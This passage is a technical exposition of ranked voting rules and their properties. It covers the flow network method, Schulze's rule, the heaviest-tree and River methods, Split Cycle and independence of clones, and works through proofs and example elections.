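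Ding and colleagues mention a possible objection to Neutral Reversal, that two opposite ballots might count in favour of the candidates in the middle of both and against those who come first on one and last on the other. This doesn't support the raw-vote rule, because any two opposite ballots add the same twelve votes, whoever is in the middle. A better defence is that a given margin means less in a larger and more divided electorate, so a rule might reasonably report fewer distinctions there. This could justify moving from a ranking to a tie, but it gives no reason for B to have been above A at the start.

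### Why Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs are indifferent to the choice

When ballots are complete, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs give the same result whether they use raw vote counts or margins. For Kemeny's rule, as shown earlier, raw counts add the same number of minority votes to every order's total. For ranked pairs, the winning side of a contest with margin m has (n + m)/2 votes, so sorting the majorities by votes or by margins gives the same list.

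A circulation is different because opposite votes supply capacity. The 50 votes for D over A don't affect a rule that only compares orders, but in a circulation they allow flow to return from D to A.

When ballots are incomplete, ranked pairs can also elect different candidates depending on whether it uses margins or winning votes. Suppose voters compare only some of the candidates, and A beats B 6 to 5, B beats C 5 to 1 and C beats A 4 to 1. The margins are 1, 4 and 3, so ranked pairs by margins skips A over B and elects B. The winning votes are 6, 5 and 4, so ranked pairs by winning votes skips C over A and elects A. Kemeny's rule still gives the same result on both graphs, provided that it counts no disagreement for pairs a voter didn't compare.

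Margins and winning votes can elect different candidates in real elections. Ding and colleagues applied both measures to the rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the 2007 Govan council election, margins elect Dornan and winning votes elect Flanagan. Among the elections in their data without a Condorcet winner, the measures disagreed in two of the three political elections, and in 3% and 9% of the polls in the two online collections. Three political elections are too few to estimate a rate, but the polls suggest that the choice of measure seldom changes the winner.

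### Cancelling cycles without a limit

If we drop the limit on what can be taken from an arc, the least-squares fit mentioned earlier, which gives the Borda count, removes everything cyclic from the margins $m_{ij}$. It chooses each candidate's score $s_i$ to solve

$$\min_s \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(m_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\big)^2.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so

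$$\sum_j \big(m_{ij} - s_i + s_j\big) = 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The part left over after fitting the scores is therefore balanced at every candidate, as in a circulation. If the scores must also add up to zero, the equation gives $s_i = b_i/k$, which is the candidate's balance divided by the number of candidates, and the ranking is Borda's. The flow network method, another flow-based rule, compares candidates by how much can flow from one to the other, and it also agrees with Borda on complete ballots.

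Zwicker's analysis of Kemeny's rule is based on this split. In the fifteen-ballot example, the split subtracted 5 from each margin in the cycle, which reversed C's majority of 3 over A.

The 101 ballots are more surprising because their margins contain no majority cycle. The scores are 0.75 for A, 50.25 for B, −0.25 for C and −50.75 for D. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves 50.5 units on each arc of A→B→C→D→A and nothing on the other two pairs. Zwicker calls such a cycle "hidden" because the score differences mask it. The voters' two rankings are rotations of this cycle. The split removes 50.5 from A's majority of 1 over B, so B finishes 49.5 ahead. The raw-vote rule cancels largely the same cycle, since it can use the 50 votes for D over A. The margin rule does not cancel it, because A has a majority over D and so there is no majority for D over A to complete the cycle.

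Removing hidden cycles has an argument in its favour, which an example from Duddy and colleagues brings out. Fourteen voters rank a > b > c > d, ten rank b > c > d > a, and six rank b > a > c > d. Then groups of four voters join them, and in each group the ballots are the four rotations of a > b > c > d. Every such group is perfectly balanced, because each candidate is first, second, third and last once. The Borda ranking stays at b > a > c > d however many groups join. The majorities do not:

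| Groups added | Majorities | Margin circulation rule | Raw-vote circulation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b beats everyone | b | b |
| 1 | a and b tie | a and b | b |
| 2 to 4 | a beats everyone | a | b |
| 6 to 10 | a, b, c, d in a cycle | a | b |
| 11 or more | a, b, c, d in a cycle | a and nobody else | a and b |

Any rule that elects Condorcet winners must let these eight voters change the winner from b to a, since b beats everyone before they arrive and a beats everyone afterwards. This seems odd because the eight have no collective preference, but a defender of majorities can answer that six of them prefer a to b, and that discounting those six requires considering their opinions of c and d. The raw-vote rule cannot be defended on either ground, because it fails to elect the Condorcet winner when two groups have joined, and enough balanced groups can still change its result.

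*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* uses the split for data in which most comparisons are missing. Each pair is then weighted by the number of people who compared it, and the scores no longer reduce to the Borda count. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls the method HodgeRank, after Hodge theory, which supplies the decomposition. The method also reports the part of the margins that the scores leave unexplained, to show how far the ranking can be trusted. One measure is this part's share of the sum of the squared margins, which is 75/83, or about 90%, for the fifteen ballots and a third for the 101 ballots.

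In a test on Netflix ratings of six films, *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* found a cyclic share of 30% for the best-fitting ranking. Most of the inconsistency involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose places changed from one ranking method to another. This information is useful for a film catalogue but can mislead in an election, because a high cyclic share doesn't mean that the majorities conflict. In the 101-ballot election, a third of the squared margins is cyclic, yet the majorities form the consistent order A > B > C > D.

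## Comparing candidates by the flow or the tree of victories between them

When A beats B and B beats C, A has an indirect victory over C, whatever the result of their direct contest. The rules described so far use such chains to find the cycles they must break. Other rules measure how strongly victories lead from one candidate to another, without cancelling any cycles. They do this either for each pair of candidates or through a tree of victories that leads from one candidate to all the others.

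### Adding up every chain

A. A. Gvozdik proposed the flow network method in 1987, and A. R. Belkin and Gvozdik extended it in 1989, but both papers appeared only in Russian. Bubboloni and Gori (2016), in *The flow network method*, rediscovered it and learned of the earlier work from a referee. They motivate the method with sports rankings. In Italy's top basketball league, each of the 16 teams plays every other team twice, so counting wins ranks them fairly at the end of the season, but partway through, some teams have had harder opponents than others. Suppose A has beaten B and C twice each, while B has beaten C five times. B has the most wins, 5 to A's 4, but A won both of their matches.

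A flow from x to y assigns each arc an amount within its capacity so that every candidate except x and y receives as much as it sends. A circulation must also balance at x and y. The value of a flow is the net amount that leaves x, and $\varphi_{xy}$ is the largest possible value. When capacities count whole votes or matches, $\varphi_{xy}$ is also the largest number of chains from x to y that use each vote or match at most once. The flow network method places x at least as high as y when $\varphi_{xy} \ge \varphi_{yx}$.

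Bubboloni and Gori illustrate the method with four teams:

| Pair | Wins for the first team | Wins for the second team |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 | 2 |

Four chains lead from A to B: A→B, A→C→B, A→D→B and A→D→C→B. There can't be a fifth, because B lost only four matches and every chain to B ends with one of them. Only two chains lead from B to A, B→C→A and B→D→A, because B won only two matches.

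By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow from x to y equals the smallest total capacity leaving any group that contains x but not y. In this example, the smallest total always belongs either to x alone or to everyone except y, so each flow is the smaller of x's wins and y's losses.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
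| B | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | – | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 5 | 5 |

A, C and D are all above B, and C is above D by 5 to 4. A is level with both C and D, so A and C are the joint winners. A ties with C even though it won only half its matches and lost to C by 2 to 1. At most four chains can lead from C to A, because A lost only four matches, and all four of A's wins can start a chain to C.

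D is level with A and A is level with C, but C is above D, so the result isn't a ranking with ties. Bubboloni and Gori prove that the method always compares every pair, and that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Such a relation is called complete and quasi-transitive. It has no strict cycles, so at least one candidate always has nobody above them. Every complete and quasi-transitive relation is also the result of some set of matches, so the method guarantees no further structure.

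The proof starts from an inequality that Ralph Gomory and T. C. Hu published in 1961:

$$\varphi_{xz} \ge \min(\varphi_{xy}, \varphi_{yz}).$$

The inequality $\varphi_{xz} \ge \min(\varphi_{xy}, \varphi_{yz})$ holds because any group that separates x from z must also separate x from y or y from z, depending on which side y is on. Now suppose that x is above y, y is above z, and $\varphi_{xy} \ge \varphi_{yz}$. Then $\varphi_{xz} \ge \varphi_{yz} > \varphi_{zy}$. The same inequality gives $\varphi_{zy} \ge \min(\varphi_{zx}, \varphi_{xy})$. Since $\varphi_{xy} > \varphi_{zy}$, the minimum must be $\varphi_{zx}$, so $\varphi_{zy} \ge \varphi_{zx}$. Therefore $\varphi_{xz} > \varphi_{zx}$, and x is above z. The case $\varphi_{xy} < \varphi_{yz}$ is similar.

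The balance of a candidate's wins and losses limits the result much as it does for circulations. A candidate with more losses than wins can't win, because some other candidate is always above it. All the candidates are tied exactly when each has as many wins as losses, which is also when a maximum circulation removes every vote.

### Complete ballots and the Borda count

When every pair meets equally often, as with complete ballots, the method gives the same ranking as the Borda count. Gvozdik stated this without proof, and Bubboloni and Gori prove it. If $o(x)$ is the number of votes for x over all other candidates, then

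$$\varphi_{xy} - \varphi_{yx} = o(x) - o(y).$$

Some group S contains x but not y and has outgoing capacity exactly $\varphi_{xy}$. Replacing x with y in S lowers this capacity by exactly $o(x) - o(y)$, because each pair has the same total number of votes. The new group contains y but not x, so $\varphi_{yx}$ is at most $\varphi_{xy} - (o(x) - o(y))$. Exchanging the roles of x and y gives the opposite inequality.

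In the fifteen-ballot election, 16 votes can flow from A to B, 11 directly and 5 through C. From B to A, 13 can flow, 4 directly and 9 through C. The difference of 3 equals the difference between A's Borda count of 17 and B's of 14. B and C can each send 14 votes to the other, so they tie.

The method therefore fails the Condorcet criterion, as Borda's rule does, on the earlier ballots of three A > B > C and two B > C > A. A is the Condorcet winner, but the maximum flow from A to B is only the 3 direct votes, because nobody ranks C above B. The maximum flow from B to A is 4, with 2 votes direct and 2 through C, so B wins by 4 to 3. The Smith set contains only A, so B's victory violates the Smith criterion too.

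Applying the method to the margin graph solves both problems. No arc leads from an outsider into the Smith set, so nothing can flow from an outsider to a member, while every member can send each outsider at least its margin over that outsider. All the winners are therefore in the Smith set, and a Condorcet winner always wins alone. In the fifteen-ballot election, A can send 5 to C through B, and C can send 3 to A directly. The full order is A > B > C.

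Switching to margins loses information when some pairs meet more often than others. In another example from Bubboloni and Gori, A draws 1–1 with both B and C, and C beats B in their only match. C can send 2 units of flow to A, one directly and one through B, while A can send only 1 to C. Similarly, A can send 2 to B, while B can send only 1 to A. The order by flow is therefore C > A > B. Placing A in the middle seems sensible because it drew with both other teams. On the margin graph, the draws disappear and A is level with both. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs accept any order with C above B, so they also allow A to come first or last.

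### Using only the strongest chain

Markus Schulze's rule also compares chains in each direction, but it uses only the strongest chain each way. The strength of a chain is the capacity of its weakest arc. If $s_{xy}$ is the strength of the strongest chain from x to y, then x ranks above y when $s_{xy} > s_{yx}$, and the winners are the candidates with nobody ranked above them. These strengths satisfy the same inequality as the flows, so the earlier proof also shows that Schulze's strict comparisons are transitive.

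With the margins from the fifteen ballots, the strongest chain from A to C is A→B→C, with strength 5, and the strongest from C to A is the direct arc, with strength 3. These strengths equal the flows because only one chain runs in each direction. Both rules rank the candidates A > B > C.

On the raw votes the strengths are 10 and 9, so A is still above C. With complete ballots, arcs have the same order of strength by votes as by margin, and any chain with a losing arc is weaker than a chain of majorities. Schulze's rule therefore gives the same result on both graphs, as Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs do.

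Schulze's rule meets the Condorcet and Smith criteria. Every chain from a candidate outside the Smith set to a member of it includes an arc on which an outsider lost to a member, so the chain's weakest arc has fewer than half the votes. The direct arc from the member to the outsider has more than half, so the member ranks above the outsider.

Schulze first proposed his rule in 1997. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) presents it as a small modification of minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Minimax fails the Smith criterion, and in an earlier example it chose D, who lost every contest by 1. Schulze's rule ranks D last because no chain of majorities starts from D. Schulze cites simulations in which the two rules agreed in almost 99% of cases.

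More organizations use this rule than any other that always elects the Condorcet winner. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, the Wikimedia Foundation used it to elect trustees in 2008, 2009 and 2011, and the Spanish city of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016. By October 2026, Schulze had counted more than 200 organizations using it, with over four million members in total.

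Bubboloni and Gori prefer the total flow because it counts the weaker chains as well as the strongest one. In their example with two draws, every strongest chain has strength 1, so Schulze's rule declares a three-way tie even though C beat B. The tie depends on measuring a draw by its number of wins. If strength is the margin, C ranks above B, and A is level with both.

In the five-candidate election from earlier, where D beats A by 6, it matters more whether smaller chains should count. The chains A→C→D and A→E→D each have strength 4, so together they let A send 8 to D, more than the 6 that D can send back. The total flow on margins therefore elects A, as Kemeny's rule does. Schulze's rule compares a single chain of strength 4 with D's majority of 6 and elects D, as ranked pairs does.

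Adding the chains uses more of the evidence, but they may not be independent evidence. C and E are clones, so the chain through E may exist only because somebody nominated a second candidate much like C.

### Flow when every majority counts equally

Gori (2023), in *A solution for abstract decision problems based on maximum flow value*, applies the flow method to a graph that records only who beats whom. Every majority gets an arc of capacity 1, whatever its size, and tied pairs get no arc. The largest flow from x to y is then the largest number of chains of majorities from x to y that share no arcs. Gori regards each of these chains as an independent argument for x over y. A candidate belongs to the justifiable set if it has at least as many arguments against each rival as that rival has against it, and the corresponding voting rule elects this set. Gori's later work refers to a "maximum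 flow value set" from 2024, which seems to be the same solution.

Gori proves that the justifiable set is never empty. It is a subset of the admissible set, the candidates who have a chain of majorities back to everyone with a chain to them. The rule therefore satisfies the Smith and Condorcet criteria. It always includes any candidate who loses to nobody, even one with several ties, and never elects a Condorcet loser, who loses to everybody. The calculation can be done separately for each connected group at the top of the graph, so deleting candidates outside the Smith set doesn't change the winners.

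If no pair is tied, every pair has exactly one arc, so the formula for equally many meetings applies, and the difference in flow between two candidates is the difference in their number of head-to-head victories. The flow rule is then the same as Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most victories minus defeats. With ties, the two rules can differ, as in this six-ballot example from Gori's paper. Three voters rank A > B > C > D > E, one ranks E > D > C > A > B, and two rank B > E > D > C > A. A beats B by 4 to 2 and ties with C, D and E. B beats C, D and E by 5 to 1 each. Copeland's rule elects B, which has three victories and one defeat. The flow rule elects A alone, because no arc leads to A. That seems the better result, since A is unbeaten and beats B.

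Because the rule ignores margins, it often fails to separate candidates. The fifteen-ballot election is a three-way tie, because one chain leads from each candidate to each of the others. In the four-candidate election of Aazami and Bray, A and B each have two victories and win jointly.

### The heaviest tree

Pairwise flows compare each pair of candidates separately. *The maximum-weight arborescence network solution* (Gori, September 2026) proposes a rule based on a single structure that covers all the candidates. An arborescence is a tree of arcs that leads from one candidate, the root, to all the others, with exactly one arc into each of them. Its weight is the total capacity of its arcs. The rule elects the root of the heaviest tree, or the roots of all the heaviest trees if several tie.

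For the fifteen ballots, the heaviest tree with each root is:

- A→B→C, with weight 11 + 10 = 21.
- B→C→A, with weight 10 + 9 = 19.
- C→A→B, with weight 9 + 11 = 20.

A wins. C is the runner-up by this measure, although Kemeny's order puts B second.

Gori points out that Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule follow the same scheme with other kinds of graph. Borda's rule uses a star, with an arc from the top candidate to every other candidate, while Kemeny's rule uses a full ranking, with an arc from each candidate to every candidate ranked below it. Every star is a tree, and every tree is part of some full ranking, so the tree rule lies between the other two.

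| Candidate at the top | Heaviest star | Heaviest tree | Heaviest full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| B | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 25 |

The last column counts the votes that agree with an order. For A the count is 27, which is the 45 votes minus the 18 that Kemeny's order overrides.

With k candidates, every tree has k − 1 arcs, so adding the same amount to every arc changes the weight of every tree equally. Doubling every arc doubles the weight of every tree. With complete ballots, vote counts and margins therefore give the same winners, provided that the losing side of each contest is given a negative margin. By margins, the three trees weigh 12, 8 and 10.

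In a three-way majority cycle, the heaviest tree with root x keeps every majority except the one against x, so the winner is the candidate with the smallest defeat. Gori proves that with up to three candidates the tree rule agrees with minimax and Schulze's rule.

### Why the root can answer every complaint

An exchange of arcs shows which candidates can't be the root of the heaviest tree. Suppose that y beats x by m, and that no chain of majorities leads from x back to y with every margin at least m. Take any tree with root x. Its path from x to y must contain some arc u→v with a margin below m. Deleting that arc cuts off a branch that has root v and contains y. Adding the arc y→x then attaches the rest of the tree below y. The result is a heavier tree with root v, so x can't win.

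Therefore, for every majority against the root of the heaviest tree, there is a chain of majorities, each at least as strong, leading from the root to the candidate that beats it. Döring, Brill and Heitzig call such a root candidate immune in *The River Voting Method*. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule also elect only immune candidates, and Split Cycle is the rule that elects all of them.

Immunity implies the Condorcet and Smith criteria. Members of the Smith set beat every outsider, and no chain of majorities leads from an outsider back to a member, so no outsider is immune. Gori proves that the tree rule satisfies both criteria and never elects a Condorcet loser or a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate.

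Rules that satisfy immunity can still elect different candidates. Gori's paper gives an example with 32 voters and candidates A, B, C and D. B beats C by 12, A beats B by 8, C beats A by 6, D beats C by 6, B beats D by 4, and A ties with D. Schulze's rule elects D, because the chain D→C→A has strength 6 and the chain A→B→D has strength 4. D's only defeat is by 4. The tree rule elects A, because the tree A→B, B→C, B→D weighs 8 + 12 + 4 = 24. The heaviest trees with root D, which are D→C→A→B (6 + 6 + 8) and D→A→B→C (0 + 8 + 12), weigh only 20.

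A tree with root D has to enter the cycle A→B→C→A somewhere, and its arc from D replaces the majority that led to that candidate. This makes the tree's total at least 6 less than the cycle's. Entering at A replaces C's majority of 6 over A with a tie, and entering at C replaces B's majority of 12 over C with D's majority of 6. The tree with root A also loses 6, by leaving out C's majority over A, but it gains 4 from B's majority over D. So D's result under the tree rule depends partly on the contests among the others. The same is true under Kemeny's rule, which also elects A. A supporter of Schulze's rule can reply that the size of B's majority over C has nothing to do with whether D deserves to beat A.

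### Building the tree greedily

River is a simpler way to build a tree. Jobst Heitzig first described it on a mailing list in 2004, and his paper with Döring and Brill appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. It changes ranked pairs by one condition:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and add each majority, unless it would close a cycle or lead to a candidate who already has an incoming arc.
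3. Elect the only candidate with no incoming arc.

On the fifteen ballots, River adds A over B and B over C, and rejects C over A because it would close a cycle. A wins, with the same tree as before. In the four-candidate election of Aazami and Bray, River adds the two largest majorities, A over C and C over D. It rejects D over A because it would close a cycle, and it rejects B over C and B over D because C and D already have incoming arcs. Then it adds A over B, and A wins.

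River's result is easier to explain because its finished tree has one arc fewer than there are candidates, while ranked pairs can keep a majority for every pair. Suppose y beats the winner x. Since x has no incoming arc, River must have rejected that majority because it would have completed a cycle. The tree therefore already contained a path from x to y whose arcs were all at least as strong as y's majority over x. This is the only path from x to y in the tree, so anyone can answer a complaint by following it. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls the tree a "rebutting diagram" for this reason.

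River is related to the heaviest tree as ranked pairs is to Kemeny's rule. Suppose all the margins are nonzero and distinct, and we raise each to the same power p, large enough that every raised margin exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. The heaviest tree must then contain the largest majority, then the next largest that can belong to the same tree, and so on. These are exactly the majorities that River adds, because any set of arcs with no cycle and no two arcs into the same candidate can be extended to a full tree.

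River and Gori's rule elect different candidates in a 23-voter election from Gori's paper. If we call the candidates A, B, C and D, then A beats C by 11, B beats C by 9, C beats D by 7, D beats A by 5, B beats D by 3, and A beats B by 1. River starts with A over C, which rules out B over C. Its tree is A→C→D with A→B, which weighs 11 + 7 + 1 = 19, so it elects A. The tree B→C→D→A weighs 9 + 7 + 5 = 21, so Gori's rule elects B. Because River takes the largest majority first, it can't use two others that are fairly large, B over C and D over A. If we raise the margins to a power p, the winner under Gori's rule changes from B to A at p ≈ 1.56.

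The table gives the winners by margin in the elections discussed here.

| Election | Total flow | Schulze | Heaviest tree | River | Kemeny | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen ballots | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Aazami and Bray, four candidates | B | B | A and B | A | A | A |
| Gori, 23 voters | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| Gori, 32 voters | D | D | A | A | A | A |
| Five candidates | A | D | D | D | A | D |

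In the second and third elections, the only arc into B is A's majority of 1, so little can flow from A to B, whether by one chain or several. B has strong chains to A through C and D. Ranked pairs and River instead build their results around A's large majority over C, and B ends up below A because only A's majority of 1 over B is left to decide B's place. Neither answer seems clearly wrong. B lost to A by one vote and A lost to D by much more, but A has a chain of larger majorities back to D.

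These elections are chosen to separate the rules, so they don't show how often the rules differ. Döring and colleagues report that in preliminary simulations River agreed with ranked pairs and with Schulze's rule more often than those two agreed with each other. They also give an election with six candidates in which the three rules choose three different winners.

### Candidates whom everyone ranks below another

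River meets the Condorcet and Smith criteria, because its winners are always immune. Deleting a candidate outside the Smith set doesn't change its winner, which is also true of ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. If every voter ranks b above a, then a is Pareto-dominated, and deleting it never changes River's winner. Döring and colleagues call this property independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives and prove that ranked pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and the related Stable Voting rule all lack it.

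An election with fifteen voters illustrates the problem that it avoids:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | b > a > c > d |
| 2 | b > c > d > a |
| 2 | c > d > b > a |
| 6 | d > b > a > c |

Every voter ranks b above a. The other majorities are b over c by 11, a over c by 7, d over a by 5, c over d by 3, and d over b by 1. Ranked pairs locks b over c, a over c and d over a, then skips c over d because it would complete a cycle with d over a and a over c. It then locks d over b, so d wins. Without a, ranked pairs locks b over c and c over d, skips d over b, and elects b. Kemeny's rule also elects d when a is in the election and b when it is not. Its best order is d > b > a > c with a, overriding only c over d, and b > c > d without a.

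River elects b in both cases. It first adds b over a, which excludes d over a because each candidate can have only one incoming arc. It then adds b over c, which excludes a over c, so a has no outgoing arc and can't affect the other candidates. The general proof works the same way. Whenever a beats some candidate z, b beats z by at least as much, so River considers b over z before a over z. Tied margins need a suitable order, such as one based on a single voter's ranking.

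Döring and colleagues argue that the property protects against manipulation by someone who copies an existing proposal and makes it a little worse for everybody. This danger is realistic when the options are budgets or draft laws, but less so in an election for office, where the guarantee no longer applies if a single voter prefers a to b. They also prove a stronger version for River that doesn't require unanimity, only that b does at least as well as a against every other candidate and beats a by at least as much as the margin in any other contest involving a.

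## Testing the rules with clones

Independence of clones, unlike River's protection against Pareto-dominated copies, still applies when voters disagree about which copy is better. The fifteen-ballot election is enough to show which rules have this property.

### Splitting A in two

In that election A beats B by 7, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 3. Suppose that A₁ and A₂ run in place of A. Every voter puts both of them where A stood, eight with A₁ first and seven with A₂ first. The margins are now:

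- A₁ and A₂ each beat B by 7.
- B beats C by 5.
- C beats A₁ and A₂ by 3 each.
- A₁ beats A₂ by 1.

| Rule | With A | With A₁ and A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A | C |
| Margin circulation | A | C |
| Raw-vote circulation | A | A₁, A₂ and C |
| Flow, counting only who beats whom | A, B and C | A₁ and C |
| Total flow on margins | A | A₁ |
| Ranked pairs | A | A₁ |
| Schulze | A | A₁ and A₂ |
| Split Cycle | A | A₁ and A₂ |
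| Heaviest tree | A | A₁ and A₂ |
| River | A | A₁ or A₂, depending on the tie-break |

The first four rules fail the test. With only A in the race, Kemeny's rule can override either B's majority of 5 over C or C's majority of 3 over A. It overrides the smaller one, and A wins. Replacing A with two clones creates two majority cycles, one through each clone. The rule can still override B's majority of 5, but the alternative is now to override C's majorities over both clones, which total 6. The best order is therefore C > A₁ > A₂ > B, so A's side loses the election by nominating a second candidate.

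The margin circulation rule gives the same winner. Every cycle uses B's majority over C, so at most 5 units can flow. One of them can take the longer route A₁→A₂→B→C→A₁, for a total of 4 × 3 + 4 = 16. No circulation is larger, because putting C at level 2, the clones at level 1 and B at level 0 also gives a total charge of 16. A maximum circulation cancels all of B's majority over C but only 5 of the 6 votes in C's combined lead over the two clones. The strong maximum circulation leaves part of C's lead over each clone, so C wins alone.

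Replacing A with the clones A₁ and A₂ raises C's balance on the raw votes from −2 to +1, because C has a margin of 3 over each clone instead of over A alone. The balances of A₁, A₂ and B are +5, +3 and −9. The maximum circulation cancels 81 of the 90 votes, and the remaining nine are all against B, so C shares the win with both clones.

The raw-vote rule can fail even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the earlier election with 101 ballots, C and D, whose entry makes A lose to B, are clones of B. Kemeny's rule and the margin circulation rule can't fail this way, because they always elect members of the Smith set. If somebody clones the Condorcet winner, the clones beat everyone else and one of them wins, while if somebody clones another candidate, the Condorcet winner still beats everybody and wins. These two rules are vulnerable only in elections without a Condorcet winner, which are rare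 in politics but common in small online polls.

### Adding margins and comparing them

Adding A₂ changed no voter's opinion of C, but any rule that adds up margins now counts C's majority of 3 twice. Ranked pairs compares margins one at a time, so no number of majorities of 3 can outweigh a majority of 5. It locks the two majorities of 7 and then B over C, skips both of C's majorities, and locks A₁ over A₂. Schulze's rule compares the strongest chains, which still have strength 5 from either clone to C and 3 in the other direction.

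The exponent family that connects Kemeny's rule with ranked pairs shows where the change happens. The choice is now between penalties of $5^p$ and $2 \cdot 3^p$, which are equal when

$$p = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(5/3)} \approx 1.36.$$

C wins below this value and A₁ above it. With k clones of A, the second penalty becomes $k \cdot 3^p$, so the threshold rises to about 2.15 for three clones and 4.5 for ten. For any fixed exponent, enough clones make C win. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, conclude from the known failure of Kemeny's rule that the family isn't clone-proof, and this example extends the conclusion to every exponent. Their theorem that large exponents give ranked pairs doesn't apply here because it requires all the margins to be different, and two clones always have equal margins against everyone else.

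The heaviest-tree rule also adds up margins, yet it passes. Measured in votes, the heaviest trees now weigh 30 with root A₁ or A₂, 29 with root C and 28 with root B. Without the clone they weighed 21, 20 and 19, so each total has risen by 9. Each candidate except the root has exactly one incoming arc, so a new clone adds only one arc to a tree. That arc can be C's nine-vote arc to a clone even when a clone is the root, as in the tree A₁→B→C→A₂. Gori proves that, in general, adding clones raises the best weight by the same constant for the clone group and for every candidate outside it.

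River also allows only one arc into each candidate, and Döring and colleagues list independence of clones among its properties. In this election it starts with two tied majorities of 7, A₁ over B and A₂ over B, and can add only one of them. The candidate whose majority it adds wins.

### More routes for a flow

Total flow on margins survives two clones, because A₁ can still send 5 to C and receives only 3. It fails when there are three clones whose supporters disagree in a cycle. Suppose five voters each order the clones A₁ > A₂ > A₃, A₂ > A₃ > A₁ and A₃ > A₁ > A₂. Then A₁ beats A₂, A₂ beats A₃ and A₃ beats A₁, each by 10 votes to 5, and C still beats each of them by 3. C can now send 8 units to A₁:

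- 3 directly;
- 3 through A₃;
- 2 through A₂ and then A₃, which fills the arc from A₃ to A₁.

The maximum flow from A₁ to C is 5, because all of it must use the arc from B to C. By symmetry, C beats each clone by 8 to 5. C also beats B by 9 to 5, so C is the only winner. The disagreement among the clones gives C extra routes to each of them.

Adding a clone can also change which of two other candidates wins. In the earlier five-candidate election, total flow elects A, but it elects D if E, a clone of C, is removed.

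On raw votes with complete ballots, the flow method gives the Borda ranking, and Borda's rule can reward a party for nominating a weaker copy of its own candidate. In an example from Berker and colleagues, 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. If a clone b₂ joins and every voter ranks it directly below b, the winner changes from a to b, which has 138 Borda points to a's 124.

### Why ranked pairs passes, and what ties do to it

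Tideman introduced independence of clones in the same 1987 paper as ranked pairs. An order passes Zavist and Tideman's test for ranked pairs if there is a strong enough chain from each candidate down to every lower one. This test gives a short proof that adding clones never removes a possible winner. If an order passes with A in the race, we can replace A with its clones, in the order that ranked pairs gives them when nobody else runs. The new order also passes, because a chain that used to go through A can go through any clone, since clones have the same margins against outsiders, and a chain between two clones can stay within the group. A clone is at the top of the new order exactly when A was at the top of the old one.

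We also need to show that clones create no new winners. Suppose the margins without the extra clones are all nonzero and all different. If an order placed an outsider between two clones, the test would require a chain from that outsider to the clone below it, or from the clone above it to the outsider. That chain would contain another outsider placed between two clones, whose contest with the group had a larger margin. The same argument would apply to the second outsider, then to a third, and so on, but the margins can't keep growing because there are finitely many candidates. So the clones are always adjacent in the order, and merging them gives an order from the smaller election.

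Ties in the rest of the election can break this second argument. Consider five candidates with the following margins, where all the other pairs tie:

- B beats C, D beats C and A beats E, by 10 each.
- A beats B and C beats A, by 8 each.
- E beats D by 6, D beats A by 4 and B beats D by 2.

Once ranked pairs has locked B over C, it can lock only one of the two majorities of 8. If it locks A over B, it then locks E over D, and A wins. If it locks C over A, B wins. D can't win either way, because it loses to both E and B, and ranked pairs can't skip both defeats. It skips the defeat by E only if it has locked D→C→A→E, which includes C over A, and the defeat by B only if it has locked D→A→B, which includes A over B.

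With two clones of A, the rule can make both choices by locking A₁ over B, then C over A₂, and skipping the other two majorities of 8. Both chains then exist, one through each clone, and the order is D > A₁ > B > C > A₂ > E. Tideman's original definition elects every candidate who wins under some way of breaking ties, so adding a second A makes D a winner.

In 1989 Zavist and Tideman repaired ranked pairs by breaking every tie with the ballot of one fixed voter. They list the voter's preferred candidate first in each tied pair, then sort the pairs by first candidate in the order of the ballot, and by second candidate when the first is the same. The voter ranks the clones together, so the rule considers A₁'s contests with B and C in the same order as A₂'s and can no longer treat the two clones in opposite ways.

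The drawback is that one voter's ballot has a special role. Tideman suggested electing every candidate who wins with at least one voter as the tie-breaker. This treats all voters equally again, and Berker and colleagues confirm that this version remains independent of clones.

### Split Cycle and spoilers who aren't clones

Split Cycle, which elects every immune candidate, doesn't need a repair of this kind. As Holliday and Pacuit (2023) define it in *Split Cycle*, the rule marks every majority with the smallest margin in each majority cycle. After going through all the cycles, it discards the marked majorities. The candidates with no remaining defeats win.

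In the split election there are three cycles: one through A₁, one through A₂ and one through both. The weakest majorities in the first two are C's over the clones, and the weakest in the third is A₁'s over A₂. Removing these leaves only the majorities over B and over C, so A₁ and A₂ both win. Adding a second clone can't change which outsiders' majorities survive. If such a majority is the weakest in a cycle through several clones, it is also the weakest in a shorter cycle through just one.

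Holliday and Pacuit also propose a stronger protection, because a spoiler need not be a clone. Their example is a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican > Democrat > Progressive |
| 29 | Democrat > Progressive > Republican |
| 34 | Progressive > Democrat > Republican |

Instant runoff removes the Democrat first and elects the Progressive. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have won by 66 to 34. The Republican isn't a clone of anyone, so independence of clones, which instant runoff satisfies, doesn't apply here.

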